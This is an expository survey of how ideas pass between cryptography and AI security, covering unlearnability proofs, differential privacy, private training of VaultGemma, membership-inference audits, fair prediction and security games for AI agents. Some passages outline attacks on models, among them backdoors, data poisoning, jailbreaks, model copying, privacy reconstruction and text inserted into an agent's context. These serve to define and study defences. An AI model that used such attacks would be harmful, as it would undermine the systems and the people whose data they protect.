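# Transferring techniques between cryptography and AI security research

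## What cryptography and AI security do, and the concepts they share

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute safely when other people want to eavesdrop, forge or cheat. It grew out of secret writing, and encryption is still its best-known product. Since the 1970s cryptographers have added digital signatures, protocols that let rivals compute a joint result without pooling their data, and ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. AI security, a much younger field, is the study of how people attack machine learning systems, steal them, tamper with them or make them leak data, and how to prevent this.

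A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples. A training algorithm turns data into a model, which then classifies new inputs or generates text and images. Attacks are possible at every stage, and the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan go through them in order in the first lecture of MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026). During development, somebody who contributes training data can poison it, and a firm that trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answer. Once the model is in use, an attacker can alter an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, word a request so that a chatbot breaks its safety rules (a jailbreak), or send enough queries to build a copy of the model.

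The two fields have traded ideas since the 1980s. Here, a *transfer* is one field's use of a definition, assumption, construction, attack or working norm that the other developed. The term is unrelated to "transfer learning", the reuse of a trained model on a new task. The earliest transfer went from cryptography to the theory of learning, well before AI security had a name. It showed that some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned efficiently. The proof relies on several cryptographic concepts.

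### What a security claim consists of

An *adversary* is the attacker in a security definition. Cryptographers describe it by what it can see, what it can ask for and how much computing it can do. An adversary that can choose messages and have the system encrypt them (a chosen-plaintext attack) is stronger than an eavesdropper that only sees encrypted messages.

A *security game* restates the claim "this is safe" as a contest between a challenger and an adversary, with an exact rule for when the adversary wins. For encryption, the adversary names two messages, the challenger flips a coin to choose which one to encrypt, and the adversary wins by identifying the encrypted message, which blind guessing does half the time. *Computational Secrecy* (Kalai, 2025) describes perfect secrecy as a game that every adversary, however powerful, wins with probability exactly 1/2. Perfect secrecy requires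 a secret key as long as all the messages it will ever protect, so modern cryptographers usually accept a weaker standard. They consider only efficient adversaries, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, and they tolerate a negligible advantage over 1/2, one that eventually shrinks below 1 divided by any polynomial in the key length.

A *hardness assumption* is the unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. One example involves the function that cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two suitable secret primes. With n = 55, the number 7 goes to 13, since 343 leaves a remainder of 13. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can easily get from 13 back to 7 by raising 13 to the 27th power and taking the remainder. Cryptographers believe that inverting the function is infeasible for everyone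 else once the primes have hundreds of digits. A function that is easy to compute but hard to invert is called a one-way function. Nobody has proved that one exists, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. According to lecture notes from Stanford, P ≠ NP might not be enough to guarantee that one-way functions exist, because it concerns the hardest instances of a problem, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for most keys.

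A *reduction* is a proof that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve a problem assumed to be hard. In a famous example from 1979, Michael Rabin showed that a procedure for finding square roots modulo n can also be used to find the prime factors of n. A scheme that can be broken only by finding these square roots is therefore as hard to break as n is to factor.

Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than negligible advantage. The advantage is the gap between how often the algorithm answers "yes" on samples from one distribution and on samples from the other. For instance, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Linear congruential generators (multiply, add a constant, take the remainder) do not qualify, because an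 observer can compute the next number from the earlier ones.

A *pseudorandom function* extends the same idea from strings to functions. It is a keyed function that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from a random function without the key. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) defined the notion and constructed one. A truly random function from 128-bit strings to single bits would need a table of 2^128 random bits, which is far too large to store, whereas a pseudorandom one needs only a short key. An air defence system could use a pseudorandom function to identify friendly aircraft. The ground station sends a random number, and only an aircraft that holds the key can reply with the function's output on that number.

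Their construction is a tree with the key at the root. A generator expands the k-bit key to 2k bits. The first bit of the input selects the left half of that output if it is 0 and the right half if it is 1. The generator then expands the selected half, the second bit selects a half of the new output, and so on. Input 101 selects right, left, right. A 128-bit input takes 128 runs of the generator, although the tree has 2^128 leaves.

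The proof compares the real tree with a series of partly random trees, in which all strings at a certain level are truly random and only those below it come from the generator. The series starts with the pseudorandom function and ends, 128 steps later, with a random function. If an attacker can distinguish these two functions with advantage 0.1, its average advantage per step must be 0.1/128, or about 0.0008. Each step replaces generator outputs with random strings, so an attack on the function becomes an attack on the generator with an advantage 128 times smaller, which is still far from negligible.

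### Rivest's comparison of the "sister fields"

In the 1991 paper *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, compared the vocabularies of the two subjects. He called machine learning and cryptanalysis (the study of how to break cryptographic schemes) "sister fields". A cryptanalyst usually knows the general system but not the key. Finding the key means identifying one function in a known family from its inputs and outputs, and a learning algorithm does much the same.

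| Cryptanalysis | Machine learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Target function | The analyst normally knows the key's length; the learner may not know how complex the target is |
| Key space | Class of possible targets | Encryption functions must be invertible, targets need not be |
| Known-plaintext attack | Learning from random examples | A learner in the standard theory must cope with every distribution of examples |
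| Chosen-plaintext attack | Membership query: ask for the function's value at a chosen input | Learners may also get to ask whether a whole hypothesis is right |
| Recovery of the key | Exact identification | Learners often settle for a good approximation |
| Unicity distance | Sample complexity | A learner may face infinitely many candidates |

The row on queries matters most for what came later. In both fields, being able to choose the queries can make a hard problem tractable. Rabin also designed a signature scheme in which a forger who knows only the public key must factor a large number, but one who can get the signer to sign specially constructed messages obtains the factors. Dana Angluin showed that a learner with membership and equivalence queries can exactly identify any finite automaton (a simple machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it) with a polynomial number of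 them. Without queries, finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of random examples is NP-complete.

Unicity distance is Claude Shannon's measure of how much ciphertext an analyst must intercept before only one key makes sense. It equals the uncertainty in the key, in bits, divided by the redundancy of the language per letter. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty. At Rivest's figure of 2.3 bits of redundancy per English letter, about 38 letters should be enough. (Textbooks that use 3.2 bits get 28.) Unicity distance measures only the data needed, not the time it takes to find the key. The unlearnability results concern cases where there is enough data to determine the answer but no feasible way to compute it.

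Practical and theoretical cryptography treat approximate recovery differently. A working codebreaker wants the exact key, and real ciphers seldom admit useful approximations. Theoretical definitions of security, however, rule out even partial success. Rivest saw that this is why theorems based on them have implications for learning, where an approximation usually counts as success.

Rivest had less to report in the other direction. Some ciphers encrypt each bit by combining it with a secret function of the last n bits of ciphertext. An analyst who learned an approximation that agreed with the function 99% of the time could read 99% of the message. His main suggestion was therefore that designers avoid function families with known learning algorithms, such as formulas in which every input bit appears only once. He called this speculative and left it for others to test.

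### Valiant's unlearnable functions

Learning theory needed its own definition of success before any theorem could cross over. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, supplied it, and researchers now call a close variant PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". An unknown function c comes from a known class. The learner receives inputs drawn from an unknown distribution D, each with its label c(x), and outputs a hypothesis h. The requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, h disagrees with c on less than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that means a hypothesis at least 95% accurate in 99 runs out of 100. The running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, and the learner must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution. (Valiant's original version was stricter in one respect: the hypothesis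 could miss positive cases but never accept a negative one.)

Valiant proved that three classes of logical formula are learnable, then argued that not everything a polynomial-size circuit can compute is learnable, offering "circumstantial evidence from cryptography". Suppose an encryption function withstands chosen-plaintext attack, meaning that nobody can work out the function, or an approximation to it, from its values at many chosen inputs. Anyone who holds the key can compute the function easily, but it is by definition not learnable. Later in the paper, Valiant replaced this informal evidence with a theorem, citing new work on pseudorandom functions that at that point assumed factoring is hard. The 1986 journal version of that work, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, assumed only that some one-way function exists.

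The reduction is short enough to do with numbers. Take a pseudorandom function f from 128-bit inputs to one bit. Suppose somebody has an efficient learner that asks for a million values of f at inputs of its choice and then outputs a hypothesis h with accuracy 0.6. Now put a black box on the table that contains either f, under a random key, or a truly random function. The learner gives a way to tell which:

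1. Run the learner, and answer each of its queries with the value from the box.
2. When it outputs h, pick a random input x that it never asked about.
3. Get the box's value at x. If it equals h(x), answer "pseudorandom"; otherwise answer "random".

When the box contains f, h(x) matches the box's value at x with probability 0.6. (Leaving out the million inputs already used changes this by a fraction of about 2^−108.) When the box contains a random function, its value at x is a random bit independent of everything the learner saw, so h(x) matches it with probability exactly 0.5 for any learner. The advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A pseudorandom function by definition allows only a negligible advantage, so the learner cannot exist unless the assumption behind f is false.

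Repeating the test makes an advantage of 0.1 decisive. If we test h on 1,000 fresh inputs instead of one and answer "pseudorandom" when more than 550 match, the verdict is wrong less than 1% of the time, provided h has accuracy 0.6 for the key in the box. The argument still holds if the learner sometimes fails. If it reaches 0.6 in 90% of runs and guesses in the rest, the match rate is 0.59 and the advantage is 0.09. The argument does require long inputs, because with 20-bit inputs a million queries would cover nearly the whole table and the learner could memorise it.

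The learner has enough information to identify the key but cannot do the computation needed to find it. If the key has 128 bits, 140 one-bit answers will normally leave only one key that fits them all, since each answer eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates.

Goldreich and colleagues also proved the converse, so unpredictability and pseudorandomness are equivalent. In their version, the predictor queries the function, chooses a new input as its "exam", and must then tell the function's value at that input from a random string. Their proof turns a distinguisher that makes 1,000 queries and has advantage 0.1 into a predictor that passes the exam with probability at least 0.50005. They also described physics as a prediction problem, in which one runs chosen experiments and hopes to infer simple laws approximately, and observed that this can fail even when the laws are simple.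 Their epigraph was Alan Turing's challenge to predict the replies of a small program he had written for a Manchester computer.

This transfer carried over a definition and the theorem that came with it. The adversary became the learner, its oracle calls became membership queries, and the proof of security became a proof that learning is impossible. Decades later, in the 2018 lecture *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, Goldwasser summarized this as "Bliss for Crypto is a Nightmare for ML". The result has held up and is still taught. MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026) gives the general form, which is that no class containing a pseudorandom function is PAC learnable, whatever form the hypothesis takes.

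However, a class is unlearnable in this sense if it contains some functions that are hard to learn under some distribution. The class of polynomial-size circuits is unlearnable because it includes ciphers, but we can't conclude from this whether photographs of cats are hard to classify.

### From all circuits to simple formulas

Polynomial-size circuits are also far more powerful than the classes that learning theorists were studying in the 1980s. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989, Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are still hard to learn.

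They wanted results that did not depend on how the learner writes down its hypothesis. Earlier hardness proofs often depended on this. For example, a formula made of two AND-clauses joined by OR is NP-hard to learn if the hypothesis must have that shape, but easy if the learner may use a slightly richer kind of formula. Such a proof leaves open whether the function itself is hard to learn.

They treated the eavesdropper, Eve, as a learner. In a public-key system, Alice publishes a function f that anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps secret the "trapdoor" that inverts it. Eve can therefore make as many pairs (f(x), x) as she likes by choosing x and encrypting it. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function, with f(x) as the input and x as the label. If Eve could learn the function from these examples, she could read messages encrypted for Alice. The learning problem is fair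 because the decryption function has a short description, namely Alice's trapdoor.

In the RSA case, each example contains an encrypted number, and its label is the last bit of the original number. Alexi and colleagues had already shown that anyone who can predict that bit even slightly better than chance can recover the whole number. A learner therefore breaks RSA if its accuracy exceeds 1/2 by any margin that shrinks no faster than 1 over a polynomial.

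The remaining problem is to make decryption simple. Decrypting means raising a number to a large secret power, which normally takes a long chain of squarings, each dependent on the last. Kearns and Valiant include the results of these squarings in the example itself. In the toy system with n = 55, the encrypted number 13 comes with its repeated squares: 13, 4, 16, 36, 31 and so on. The secret exponent 27 is 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, so decryption is now a single product, 31 × 36 × 4 × 13, which leaves remainder 7. The label is 1 because 7 is odd. The extra numbers don't help Eve, since she could have computed them herself, but they make the examples much longer. By the paper's formula, two 1,024-bit primes give examples of about 4.2 million bits.

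A very shallow circuit can compute such a product, and therefore so can a Boolean formula of polynomial size. So an efficient learner for small Boolean formulas would break RSA, and similar constructions show that it could also be used to factor an important class of integers. The same holds for finite automata and for constant-depth threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant describe as a form of simplified neural network. The trick with the squares works because a PAC learner must succeed on every distribution of examples, so the proof can choose one in which the squares are always correct. Ordinary cryptanalysis has no counterpart to this requirement. Relying on the squares makes the result less relevant in practice, because real data does not include the intermediate steps of RSA.

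Angluin's result shows that queries help in learning single automata. In 1991 Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed that, again under cryptographic assumptions, queries do not help in learning Boolean formulas, or unions or intersections of several automata. The proof uses an encryption scheme that stays secure even when the attacker can request decryptions, and it turns each of the learner's queries into such a request. The proof therefore relies on the correspondence between attack types and query types in Rivest's survey.

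### The recipe, and where the fields differ

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan teach a general procedure for this kind of work, which they propose to apply to machine learning. The steps are to define the task, model the adversary, define what it means for a solution to be secure, and state the assumption. The last step is either to build a solution and prove that it is secure if the assumption holds, or to prove that no solution can exist. For a pseudorandom function, the task is to compute a function from a short key that looks random, and the adversary is any efficient algorithm that can query it. The function is secure if no such adversary can distinguish it from a truly random one. The assumption is that one-way functions exist, and the solution is the tree construction, with its proof of security. The next sections follow these steps, beginning with the definition of security.

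Security can also rest on non-computational assumptions. MIT's list includes limits on collusion (for example, that fewer than a third of the parties conspire) and trusted hardware, with a warning about bugs and side channels, the unintended signals through which chips leak secrets. Computational assumptions are attractive because either the scheme is secure or someone has solved a problem that defeated everybody else. In Silvio Micali's words, "Either way, science wins", and the lecturers call this the win-win paradigm.

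After an impossibility proof, the advice is to weaken the definition of security, weaken the adversary or look for a different assumption. Learning theorists have long done something similar by changing what they require of the learner. Goldwasser gave the example of learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs. For arbitrary distributions, the best running time she listed was exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of variables n. If the inputs are uniformly random, the time drops to n^O(log n). If the learner can also make membership queries, it becomes polynomial.

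The lecturers also tell students to expect the analogy to be imperfect. Cryptography went from theory to practice, while AI is driven by experiment and is, in their word, "optimistic", meaning that a method that does well on test data is considered good enough to use. A model's 99% accuracy on a benchmark guarantees nothing about one patient's medical file, whereas a cryptographer would want a guarantee that holds for the worst input an attacker can find.

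The two fields also use different arithmetic. Cryptographers mostly compute exactly, over finite fields and similar systems in which numbers wrap around. Modulo 55, for example, the cubes of 6, 7 and 8 are 51, 13 and 17, with no slope to follow from one to the next. Neural networks compute over the real numbers, in practice with rounding, and training depends on small changes having small effects. A cryptographic tool built for exact arithmetic therefore needs some conversion before it can handle a network, and the conversion reduces accuracy or adds computing time.

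Sometimes it is unclear what should be proved. In classical verified computing, one party runs a program that both sides have agreed on and proves that the output is correct. In machine learning, the "program" is a model produced by randomised training on samples from some distribution, and proving that the training followed its instructions does not show that the model is accurate, fair or safe.

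## Stating the goal as a security game: privacy and fair prediction

A transfer starts by stating what an attacker must not achieve. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database, such as a census, should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork noted in a 2006 paper that this goal foreshadowed semantic security, the standard that cryptographers set for encryption in 1982. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if the ciphertext does not help an efficient eavesdropper learn anything about the message.

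Encryption can meet this standard because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. With a database, the analyst who is supposed to learn from the statistics may also be the attacker. Suppose a survey shows that nurses in a small town earn about $80,000. Anyone who knows that Ann is a nurse there now knows roughly what she earns, even if Ann never answered the survey. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal against attackers with outside knowledge. The weaker definition that replaced it requires the published results to be almost equally likely whether or not Ann's record is in the data.

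Older methods mostly regulated what a release looks like. Under k-anonymity, for instance, every row of a published table must share its identifying details with at least k − 1 other rows. If all six people in a group of six have the same diagnosis, the table still reveals it. *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4* draws the lesson that a rule about the form of the output is not enough, because it barely restricts the process that produces the output. (InstaHide, a later method for disguising training images, also lacked a precise definition of privacy, and attackers broke it.)

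A little noise doesn't solve the problem either. *Lecture 2*, from a course at Boston University, presents an attack by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim on a database with one secret bit per person. The attacker asks how many people in each subset have a 1, and each answer is off by at most E. The attacker then discards every candidate database whose count for any subset differs from the answer by more than E, and outputs any one that is left. Consider the people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in the output is 0. The true count for this subset is its size and the output's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the answer, so the subset has at most 2E members. The same bound holds for people whose true bit is 0 but whose bit in the output is 1, so at most 4E bits are wrong. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 bits right. This version needs impractically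 many questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient one that works when the noise is well below the square root of the number of people.

### Differential privacy

The new definition came from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). In its current form, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set T of possible outputs,

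Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

The 2006 paper used only ε (epsilon) and called the property "ε-indistinguishability", a term that reflects its origin in cryptography. Researchers soon added δ (delta) to allow for rare failures. δ has to be far smaller than one over the number of people in the database. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability one in a million satisfies the definition with δ = 0.000001, but in a database of a million people it exposes one person on average.

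Unlike most cryptographic definitions, this one places no limit on the adversary's computing power or outside knowledge. The easiest example is randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Respondents are asked whether they have done something embarrassing, and each flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who did it therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

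If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, an attacker who sees the response can guess the truth with 75% accuracy at best. In general the limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 88% for ε = 2. When the embarrassing answer is rare, the response changes the attacker's estimate by fewer percentage points. If 1% of people have done it, a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent has done it from 1% to 2.9%.

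The survey still gives a useful estimate of how many people are guilty. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers would be expected even if nobody were guilty. Each guilty person adds half a "yes" on average, so the remaining 150 give an estimate of 300 guilty people, with a standard error of about 31. If everyone had simply answered honestly, the standard error would have been about 14.

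Asking the same question twice, with fresh coin flips each time, doubles ε. Two matching answers have a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the attacker's confidence to 90%. Privacy losses add up this way whenever someone reuses the data, so a data holder can set a limit on the total ε and count each query toward it.

Dwork and colleagues considered a trusted server that holds everyone's true data and adds noise only to the answers. The noise must be scaled to the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1, and noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = ln 3, the reported count is off by 0.9 people on average, regardless of the database's size. This is much more accurate than randomised response, but it requires everyone to trust the server.

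### Training a model privately

In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues showed how to train neural networks this way. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters along the average. The private version goes as follows:

1. Choose the batch at random, so that each example has the same small probability of being in it.
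2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and clip it: if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. One example can move the sum by at most C, so the noise can hide its presence.
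4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
5. Add the privacy loss of this step to the running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Adding up the epsilons over thousands of steps would greatly overstate the privacy loss. Accounting software instead tracks the whole probability distribution of the loss, which grows more slowly than the sum. It also accounts for random sampling, since an example incurs no privacy loss in a step whose batch excludes it.

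When it was released, Google's VaultGemma, with a billion parameters, was the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 after 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier σ of about 0.61. Over a billion coordinates, this noise has a total length of about 19,400C, or 0.04C after dividing by the batch size. With batches of 1,000 it would be 19C, far larger than the average of the clipped gradients, which cannot be longer than C. Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), therefore recommends much larger batches and a much smaller model than one would use without privacy.

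The cost in accuracy was considerable. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from newer training methods rather than privacy, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2's data and training recipe.

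Private training harms factual knowledge most, and the model often states false facts in place of true ones. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and had another language model check each claim. VaultGemma got 39.5% of its claims right, and Gemma 3 got 50.4%. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, got 50.3%. GPT-2 got 39.1%, even though OpenAI trained it before the real articles on these topics existed. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. In a small experiment with invented facts, a pre-trained GPT-2 without privacy learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass,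 and at ε = 13 or below even 60 were not enough. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to training on trillions of words, but limiting each example's influence will always make rare facts hard to learn.

A privacy claim also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a person or a fact. Sinha and McKenna say that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know" it. That claim is somewhat stronger than the proof supports, since ε = 2 would still allow an attacker to guess with 88% accuracy. If the same passage appears in five sequences, the guarantee for all five together weakens to ε = 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000.

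An attacker would look first at repeated text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues sampled about a million training passages, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), instead chose 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The proof does not cover repeated text, so this result does not contradict it. Still, someone whose phone number appears on ten web pages might expect stronger protection from a model described as private. Sinha and McKenna recommend that developers who know which data came from which user make the user the unit of protection instead.

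The definition also doesn't cover what the people who do the training can see. Goldwasser pointed out in 2018 that the training data still need cryptographic protection while the algorithm runs, such as secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of many users' updates.

### Membership inference and privacy audits

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data set has the same disease. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* includes a 2008 attack by Homer and colleagues on averages of genomic data and a 2017 attack by Shokri and colleagues on commercial machine learning services. A typical clue is that a model predicts text from its training data unusually well.

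Salem and colleagues rewrote such attacks as games in 2023, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) restates one of them. The adversary chooses n − 1 training records and two further records, z₀ and z₁. The challenger flips a coin to decide which of the two to add, trains a model on the n records, and gives the model to the adversary. The adversary wins by correctly identifying which record the challenger added. This is the encryption game with training in place of encryption and the two records in place of the two messages. Because the adversary chooses almost all of the data, a proof covers attackers with any amount of outside knowledge.

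The encryption game's demand for a negligible advantage cannot carry over. Villa and colleagues proved this with a classifier trained on n photographs of cats and dogs. They swap the training labels one at a time and retrain after each swap. After n swaps, an accurate classifier must call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". If no single swap changes the model's behaviour noticeably, n swaps can't either, so the classifier can hardly beat a coin flip. Its accuracy is at most 1/2 plus n times the adversary's advantage. The argument has the same structure as the proof by Goldreich and colleagues for pseudorandom functions, and it assumes that training does not depend on the names of the labels.

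Villa and colleagues conclude that keeping the training data confidential in this sense conflicts with usefulness. The conflict is real if the advantage must be negligible, but not necessarily if it can be larger. With 10,000 photographs, 95% accuracy requires an advantage of at least 0.000045, while differential privacy with ε = 0.01, which is very strict, allows up to 0.0025, or about 55 times as much. Private learning therefore has to allow a small constant advantage, where encryption allows only a vanishing one. Someone has to choose that constant, and there is no theorem for deciding whether, for example, ε = 2 is a good value.

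In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued against judging attacks by their average accuracy, as researchers had done for years. Imagine 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members. One attack identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so its accuracy is 50.25%. Another flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, so its accuracy is 60%, but it is never sure about anybody. The first attack is a serious breach for 100 people, even though its average accuracy is close to chance. The researchers therefore proposed reporting the share of members that an attack finds (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as one in a thousand.

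The same figures can test a claim of differential privacy. The definition limits an attack's true-positive rate to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. For ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack may find at most 0.74% of the members. If it finds 5%, the ratio is 50, and the true ε must be at least ln 50, or 3.9. In practice, auditors use confidence intervals for both rates. The attack with rates of 60% and 40% would show only that ε is at least ln 1.5, or 0.4, so audits also have the most power at low false-positive rates.

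In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited an open-source implementation of private training with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and showed that the true value was at least 2.79. An audit can refute such a claim but cannot confirm it, because a better attack may exist. Audits have since become part of the standard tools. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (2025) describes a library that combines clipping, noise, accounting and auditing, and can compute audit figures at each training step. Google used parts of the library for VaultGemma, and Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented the library to companies that want to fine-tune models on their own data.

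### Predictions that pass for reality

In her 2018 lecture, Goldwasser also called for cryptography-style definitions of fairness, which would compare a "real" world with an "ideal" one. Work of this kind was starting to appear on algorithms that assign probabilities to people, such as a 30% chance of falling ill.

A predictor of illness is calibrated if about 30% of the people given a 30% risk fall ill, and the same holds for every other prediction. A calibrated predictor can still make large errors for particular groups. Suppose 1,000 patients are given a 30% risk and 300 of them fall ill. If 200 of the patients have asthma and 100 of those fall ill, the true rate is 50% for patients with asthma and 25% for the rest. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap,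 and the collection can include every group that some class of simple algorithms can identify.

They also gave an algorithm to achieve it, which repeatedly searches for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off and corrects those predictions. In the example, raising the prediction for asthma patients from 30% to 50% lowers the mean squared error over the 1,000 patients by 0.2 × 0.2², or 0.008. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so at most 125 corrections of this size are possible. The search is the difficult step and can be as hard as learning the groups.

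In 2021 Dwork and colleagues recast the idea as a game, under the name outcome indistinguishability. A distinguisher is given a person's data and an outcome, and must classify the outcome as real or as simulated by flipping a coin weighted by the predictor's probability. A predictor passes if no distinguisher in a given class has more than a small advantage. The predictor in the asthma example fails. A distinguisher that outputs "real" for every asthma patient who got 30% and fell ill does so for 10% of the real cases and 6% of the simulated ones. The predictor corresponds to a pseudorandom generator, and nature to true randomness.

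The strength of the definition depends on what the distinguisher sees. If it sees only the person's data and the outcome, the definition amounts to requiring that predictions be right on average in each group. If it also sees the prediction, the definition is essentially multicalibration. Stronger versions let it query the predictor about other people, or read the predictor's code. Dwork and colleagues took this as an argument for letting auditors of risk scores query the algorithm, rather than giving them only a record of past predictions.

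Two choices limit what such a predictor guarantees: the class of distinguishers and the outcome to predict. A group that no distinguisher in the class can detect gets no protection. A crime predictor trained on arrest records can pass every test and still reproduce the habits of the police, because the tests compare its predictions with arrests rather than crimes.

Ideas from fair prediction then led to new results in complexity theory. In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan had proved that any function, however complicated, has a simple stand-in that a given class of tests cannot distinguish from the original. In the language of fair prediction, the stand-in is right on average in each group. In 2024, Sílvia Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan showed that requiring it to be multicalibrated as well gives stronger versions of several known theorems.

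One of these was Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. Under the lemma, if every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on a noticeable share of inputs, then there is a sizeable set of inputs on which small circuits can barely beat a coin flip. Casacuberta and colleagues proved a version for every yes-or-no function, hard or easy. A multicalibrated predictor divides the inputs into pieces according to its prediction. In the piece where it predicts "yes" with probability 80%, the hardcore set consists of all the "no" inputs, which make up 20% of the piece, and an equal number of "yes" inputs. The tests cannot separate the two within the piece, so they do no better than chance on this set. Where the prediction is close to 0 or 1, the hardcore set is tiny, as expected, since the function is easy on those inputs. A definition written for fairness thus improved theorems from the part of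 complexity theory on which cryptography relies.

### Goals that nobody can check

In the privacy and prediction games, the challenger can tell who won by comparing two bits, but many goals in AI security have no such test.

The goal for altered images is that no "imperceptible" change makes a classifier fail. Researchers usually replace this with a numerical limit, for example that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit is easy to check, but it matches human vision poorly. Moving a picture of fine black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can change some pixels by the full 255 steps without anyone noticing. Goldwasser suggested that cryptographers could help define the classes of attack, and listed early work on rotated and shifted images. This reminded her of the early days of side-channel attacks, which formal security models had left out.

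"Harmless" output is even harder to define, and researchers don't agree on whether the problem belongs to AI safety or AI security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose dividing the fields by intent, with accidents under safety and deliberate attacks under security, but they note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem.

Villa and colleagues made the most general attempt so far to write a security game for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They describe any AI system by a learning phase and an inference phase. Flags specify whether the adversary can see the model, tamper with the training data, insert text into the model's context, or only send queries. The adversary wins unless the result is correct, useful and harmless. A separate rule excludes trivial wins, such as training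 a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The adversary's advantage is how far it raises the system's failure rate above the ordinary rate.

All of this depends on a function φ that takes a prompt, its context and a result, and returns 1 if the result is acceptable. Villa and colleagues call φ "not implementable". Usefulness alone is hard to define, since an assistant that answers "what is my next meeting?" with "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but unhelpful. φ also depends on the application, and on whether the user, the developer or a regulator decides what is acceptable.

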